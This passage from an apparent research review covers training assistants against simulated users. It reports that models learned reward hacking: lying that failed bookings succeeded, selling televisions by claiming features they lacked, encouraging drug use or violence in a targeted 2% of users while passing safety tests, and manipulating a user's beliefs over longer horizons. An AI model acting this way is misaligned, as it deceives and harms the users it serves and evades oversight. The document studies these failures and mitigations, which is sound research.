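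The simulated users often rewarded harmful replies. In the booking task, for example, the tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

Williams and colleagues then made only some therapy users easy to influence and varied their share. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else. If, for example, a harmful reply earns one point more than a good one from 2% of users and one point less from the rest, giving it to everyone lowers the average reward by 0.96, while giving it only to the 2% raises the average by 0.02. Training therefore rewards a model that can tell the groups apart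 for targeting the smaller one, and overall averages will barely change.

Mixing in standard safety data as a safeguard did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could make the model look safer than it was. The model that targeted 2% of users also scored no differently from the original model on those tests.

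Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

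These experiments show that a model can find and exploit feedback that rewards harm. They don't show how many people give such feedback, because the researchers designed the users' behaviour and chose situations where they expected problems. Testing this on real people would be costly and could raise ethical problems. Similar harmful behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

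### Exploiting a reward model over several turns

Rewarding several turns together might reduce reward hacking, because a trick that works in one reply could look odd when repeated. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* tested this in October 2026 with a model that played a clinical counsellor. Its reward model was based on psychologists' preferences rather than patients' reactions, but reward hacking could arise with any learned reward.

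In single-turn training, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In the multi-turn version, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model could see the earlier ones. The policy still exploited many of the same weaknesses. However, the reward for each conversation was the average of its replies' scores, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a reward based on how the patient fared.

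The remedy, Dynalize, updates the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model looks for suspicious habits in a sample of replies and may write a new penalty. A second model checks every reply for the habits on the current list, and the reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,n_t(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n_t$ is the number of listed habits the reply shows. A reply that starts with "Okay" and asks several questions at once would lose a full point if both habits were on the list.

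In single-turn training, the score on a separate counselling benchmark ended at 3.80 with these penalties and 3.37 without them. The penalties also kept the score high in multi-turn training. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 examples of the discovered habits didn't solve the problem, because the policy found mostly different weaknesses in the retrained model. Dynalize can react to a habit only after it appears, and it doesn't protect against harm that the language model doesn't recognise.

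### Later influence and later regret

A reward that covers more of the future can make it worthwhile to change the user. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. The first time, he dislikes them and the system receives −100. They then change his outlook, and each further one earns 100. If leaving Bob alone earns nothing, influencing him for $H$ steps earns

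$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it considers three or more steps, but not if it considers only one. Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence people, so it is only a partial solution. Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but if he already believed in conspiracy theories, the system would have an incentive to keep him believing them.

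The argument for a longer horizon is that it gives people time to discover they were misled. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants with simulated customers. If a customer needs an 8K television and none of the three on sale is 8K, an honest assistant leaves them with nothing to buy, but a dishonest one can sell them one of the three and get a good rating before it arrives. Liang and colleagues scored buying nothing as 0 and buying an unsuitable television as −1, whatever rating the customer gave.

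When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero. The assistant learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. In the other version, customers rated the assistant only after a simulation showed them whether the purchase met their needs. Satisfaction and actual benefit rose together. Human participants in an online study got better results from the assistant trained this way and were more satisfied with it. This is the strongest evidence here for waiting to collect feedback, although the training used simulated customers.

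Delayed feedback works in the television example because the customer can check the assistant's claim against something the assistant doesn't control. Delayed feedback wouldn't protect Bob, who likes what he has become and feels no regret. A long-term satisfaction score would count both a well-served user and a successfully manipulated one as satisfied.

There is less experimental evidence that longer horizons increase manipulation. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two, but they attribute this to unstable training. Their main results show that manipulation doesn't require a long horizon. In the task about risky choices, the simulated user could act on the assistant's advice and then rate later replies. The researchers had made the harmful choices feel good at first, so the assistant learned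 to encourage them. The reward reflected this initial good feeling, but the conversation ended before any regret could affect the rating.

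## Whether training against simulated users helps real ones, 2025–2026

Most multi-turn methods since 2024 train an assistant with a language model prompted to act as the user, and researchers usually test the assistant with the same kind of simulator. A high score on that test is useful only if real users behave like the simulator.

### How a role-playing model differs from a person

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained as assistants are poor at simulating users, and that better assistants are worse at it. Developers train assistants to write complete, orderly and grammatical text, while people often put little effort into a message, leave things out and refine the request as they go.

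Role-playing models are also cooperative and predictable, so the assistant trains on a narrow range of conversation histories. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, also found that these models almost never end a conversation.

These habits change how hard a task is. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested one GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench's customer-service tasks with different users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading commercial models played the customer. With two small off-the-shelf models, its success rate was about 15 and 16 points lower than with real people. With simulators trained for the role, the rate stayed within 10.3 points of the human figure.

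### Models trained to write the user's messages

A developer with conversation logs can fine-tune a model on the user's side of them. If $g$ is a short summary of what the user wanted, $u_t$ the user's messages and $a_t$ the assistant's, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_\phi(u_t \mid g, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Suh and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter user simulator on about 269,000 English conversations from WildChat. They placed a special marker after the user's last message to teach the model when to end the conversation. Training reduced its perplexity on user messages in a separate validation set from 7.4 to 4.2. A perplexity of 4.2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 4.2 equally likely next tokens.

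Assistants perform worse with trained user models. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when one played the user. The drop alone doesn't prove that the simulator is realistic, because a simulator that wrote nonsense would also lower the score. The τ-bench comparison is more informative because it includes a success rate with human users.

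### A controlled test with 283 people

A more realistic user simulator may not train a better assistant. To test this, Suh and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B against different simulators, keeping everything else the same. Each conversation had up to five exchanges. Two language models scored it from 0 to 10 on how well the assistant served the user's goal. The judges could see this goal, but the assistant could not. The average score was the GRPO reward for the whole conversation.

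They took two of the trained assistants and the starting version to 283 people, recruited online. Each person wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the three assistants, over at least five turns. At every turn, both assistants replied to the same history, the person picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from it. With ties counted as half a win, the results were:

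| Comparison | Win rate for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a role-playing model, against the starting version | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with a fine-tuned simulator, against the starting version | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, against role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training an assistant against the role-playing model gave people no detectable benefit, while training one against the fine-tuned simulator gave a modest benefit. Participants often described the second assistant's replies as more personal and better connected to the conversation, though some found them too long.

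The role-playing simulator invented the user's opening message, while every conversation with the fine-tuned simulator began with a real one from WildChat. Some of the difference in participants' choices may therefore come from training the assistant on real opening requests rather than from fine-tuning the simulator. A third assistant, trained with real openings and role-played follow-ups, could have separated the two effects, but participants didn't try one.

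People in the study also compared single replies, as Anthropic's crowdworkers had, so if a clarifying question lost its comparison, nobody answered it. The history could contain replies from both assistants, so neither controlled the conversation. The 58% is good evidence that people preferred the replies, but weaker evidence that the assistant had learned to guide a conversation. It also comes from one small model and three kinds of writing.

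### Openings, personas and size

The automated tests covered more simulators. WildBench is a set of 1,024 difficult requests from WildChat, each with a checklist for judging the answer. The assistant writes one reply to a recorded conversation, and Suh and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the reply satisfied each checklist item. The assistant that satisfied more items won the comparison. The simulators had 14 billion parameters unless the table gives another size.

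| What the assistant trained with | Wins against the starting version | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting version) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Real opening, then role-playing model | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| The same, with varied personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| The same with personas, newer 32B model | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7B | 67.9% | 60.7% |
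| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 32B | 75.0% | 64.8% |

The assistant trained with real openings won 55.2% of comparisons with the one trained on invented openings, a clear improvement. Adding personas, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors, made little difference. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained without them, which is well within chance. Even when both simulators started from real openings, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 60.0% of comparisons with the one trained with the role-playing model.

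A larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but the largest fine-tuned simulator did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger model learns more from fine-tuning on the same human messages.

The advantage over pure role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points of checklist items, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. WildBench favours a simulator trained on WildChat because both use requests from the same service, though from different conversations, so the people in the writing study are a more independent check.

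### A new partner at test time

Changing the simulator between training and testing is a cheaper check than recruiting people, and it had already exposed weak dialogue strategies in 2005. Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with every simulator, including a second fine-tuned one built from later WildChat logs. The judges' scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, included:

| Test partner | Starting version | Trained with role-playing model | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
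|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when the role-playing model plays the user, but they are almost 10 points apart when either fine-tuned simulator does. In another comparison, with an assistant trained on real openings and role-played follow-ups, the gap grew over the conversation when the fine-tuned simulator played the user.

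The test ranks the assistants correctly, but it can't replace a study with people. The assistant trained against the role-playing model scored 12 points above the starting version with both unfamiliar simulators, yet people preferred the two about equally. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this discrepancy. The same judges also scored conversations in both training and the test, so an assistant that had learned to score well with them would keep that advantage with any conversation partner.

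### Training on the logs directly

Fine-tuning a simulator requires a large collection of real conversations, which can also be used for ordinary single-turn training. In an appendix, Suh and colleagues trained a model this way, with the same judges, scoring instructions and algorithm but no simulator.

On WildBench, the assistant given single-turn training on real histories satisfied 61.0% of checklist items, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 61.5%. The single-turn assistant won 49.3% of their direct comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, so neither was detectably better. It won 57% to 63% of comparisons against the three assistants trained with the 14B role-playing simulators, so multi-turn training with an unrealistic user was worse than single-turn training on real histories.

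WildBench gives the single-turn assistant an advantage, because the benchmark and its training both involve writing one reply to a recorded history. Conversations with simulators favour the assistant trained with simulators, which had practised them. It led in tests with all five simulators, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. The user study didn't include the single-turn assistant, so nobody knows which of the two assistants people would prefer. For now, the case that simulation adds something beyond a good set of logs depends on those small leads with simulated users.

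Fine-tuned simulators also suffer from covariate shift. This one learned from people's reactions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so as the assistant changes, the simulator has to react to replies unlike any in its data. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from various points in real conversations and simulating only a few turns. That would limit the errors, but it could also end the conversation before a clarifying question has helped.

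### Rewarding a simulator for passing as human

Supervised fine-tuning rewards a simulator for predicting the exact message a person sent, although the same person might have sent many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward messages that a judge can't tell from the real one. A language model sees the person's earlier messages, the real reply and the simulated one, and gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human's) to 7 (the simulated one is). The reward is

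$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A score of 4, which means the judge can't decide, gives a reward of 0.5, and any score of 5 or higher gives 0.67. This cap removes the simulator's incentive to look more human than the actual human. In early experiments, looking more human was a sign that the simulator was exploiting the judge.

Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick the real message from pairs. In chat, they chose the simulated message 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator trained only with supervised fine-tuning. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so the 57% may reflect slight exaggeration, which the cap was meant to prevent. The 49% means that people already had trouble telling the simpler simulator's individual chat messages from real ones.

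In a transfer test on 100 users from another dialogue dataset, the simulator averaged 3.86 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.27 after supervised fine-tuning alone. Both this test and the human test evaluated the simulator's messages, so they can't establish that an assistant trained with it would serve people better.

### Simulators that rate the assistant

In the work so far, one model plays the user and others judge the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) combines these roles. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and whether the user would criticise it. The ratings serve as the reward.

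WildChat doesn't record what users thought, so Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversations and wrote the assessments for the training data. Naous and colleagues then compared the simulators' ratings with human users' own scores for 909 recorded conversations about mathematics and document writing. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.40 for the trained simulators and 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. The improvement was clear for the two smaller sizes but not for the largest. Even the trained simulators' ratings left much of the variation in people's scores unexplained.

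They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several 4-billion-parameter simulators and tested it on WildBench, with Gemini as the judge:

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting version) | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on user messages | Separate judge | 40.6% |
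| Trained to rate as well | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Trained to rate as well | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

Letting the simulator supply the ratings used less than half as much computing as a separate judge and did not lower the score. The evidence for realistic simulators is much weaker here. Fine-tuning the simulator on user messages added 0.8 points over prompting, compared with 4.9 points in the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues, where both simulators also began with real openings. Scores varied by up to about a point when the same assistant answered the questions again. These assistant results involved no human users, and WildBench was the only unfamiliar setting.

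### Teaching a simulator to be difficult

Phan and colleagues built their simulator, MIMESIS, from human conversations and a dataset in which people reported why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 behaviours found in that dataset, such as judging answers by an unstated standard, gradually changing the requirements, and refusing to answer clarifying questions.

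One agent trained with the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS as its simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, both using GRPO. They were then tested in eight UserRL environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 and the other 26.1. It scored higher with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. This is the broadest transfer test of any simulator covered here, but all nine users were language models. The simulators were checked against a τ-bench success rate measured with real people, but there is no comparable figure for people using the trained agents.

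A further method uses the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, a coaching model reads each thought and the user's next message, then writes a short note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent rescores the original reply with the note in view. Training raises the probability of each token $k$ with weight

$$w_k = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(k \mid \text{history, note}) - \log p(k \mid \text{history})]\big)$$

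With $\beta = 1$, a token that becomes twice as likely when the note is included gets a weight of 0.67, and one that becomes half as likely gets 0.33. The agent doesn't need notes after training. Adding this method to GRPO raised the average from 29.5 to 31.1, again with gains for all nine users.

### When part of the message is missing

Training against more difficult simulated users does not necessarily help an agent more. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced each sentence of a simulated customer's messages, with a fixed probability, with a marker meaning "inaudible". The simulator still had all the customer's information and behaved as if the agent had understood it, so only the information reaching the agent changed.

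With 40% of sentences masked, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on complete messages lost 12.7 points on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 10.9 on ToolWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings. Training with masked messages gave no reliable improvement on either benchmark. Mixing different amounts of masking or increasing it gradually didn't help either.

Telling the agent that messages might be incomplete made it ask about five times as often after a masked message but barely changed its success rate. Bao and colleagues also revisited 150 places in ToolWOZ where masking seemed to have removed a necessary detail. Restoring the message raised success by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of this gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that survived a check of the labels. Asking whenever anything was masked recovered only 12%, so the agent mainly needed to recognise which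 gaps mattered.

Their method, state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO), has the agent write a hidden note before every action. The note lists what the task needs, what is missing and what the agent has tried. A program reduces it to a short key, made up of the pending action, the kinds of detail already known and the result of the last tool call. Turns from different conversations with the same key form a group if they come from at least three conversations. The advantage of turn $t$ in conversation $i$ is then

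$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \text{clip}\left(\frac{\gamma^{T_i - t} R_i - \bar G}{\sigma_R},\, -3,\, 3\right)$$

where $A_i$ is GRPO's usual advantage, $R_i$ the final reward, $T_i$ the number of turns, $\bar G$ the group's average discounted reward and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of rewards for the task. Clipping keeps the added term between −3 and 3.

Suppose half of all attempts at a restaurant booking succeed, so $A_i$ is 1 or −1 and $\sigma_R$ is 0.5. In three conversations, the agent knows the area and the day but not the number of people. In one, it asks for the number and completes the booking two turns later. In the other two, it searches again and fails. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted rewards are 0.90, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.30. The question gets an advantage of 2.2 and each search gets −1.6. If all three conversations had succeeded two turns later, each turn would have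 kept an advantage of 1, because the choice between asking and searching would have made no difference to the reward.

The table shows success on ToolWOZ for the 4-billion-parameter agent:

| Training | Tested with complete messages | Tested with 40% masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| GRPO, complete messages | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| GRPO, 40% masked | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| STAGPO, complete messages | 88.1% | 80.8% |
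| STAGPO, 40% masked | 87.1% | 81.5% |

The training method matters more here than the simulated user the agent trains with. STAGPO trained on complete messages handles masked ones almost as well as STAGPO trained on masked ones. The difference was larger for a 2-billion-parameter agent, which scored 72.9% after training on complete messages and 76.8% after training on masked ones. Writing notes wasn't enough by itself, since GRPO with the same notes did much worse than STAGPO at that size. The exact gains are uncertain because most of the 4-billion-parameter results come from single training runs, and three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points.

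The transfer tests changed only how much of the message was masked, and no people took part. The marker also signals to the agent that something is missing. If a person forgot to mention the number of guests, there would be no marker, and the agent would have to notice the gap from the task alone.
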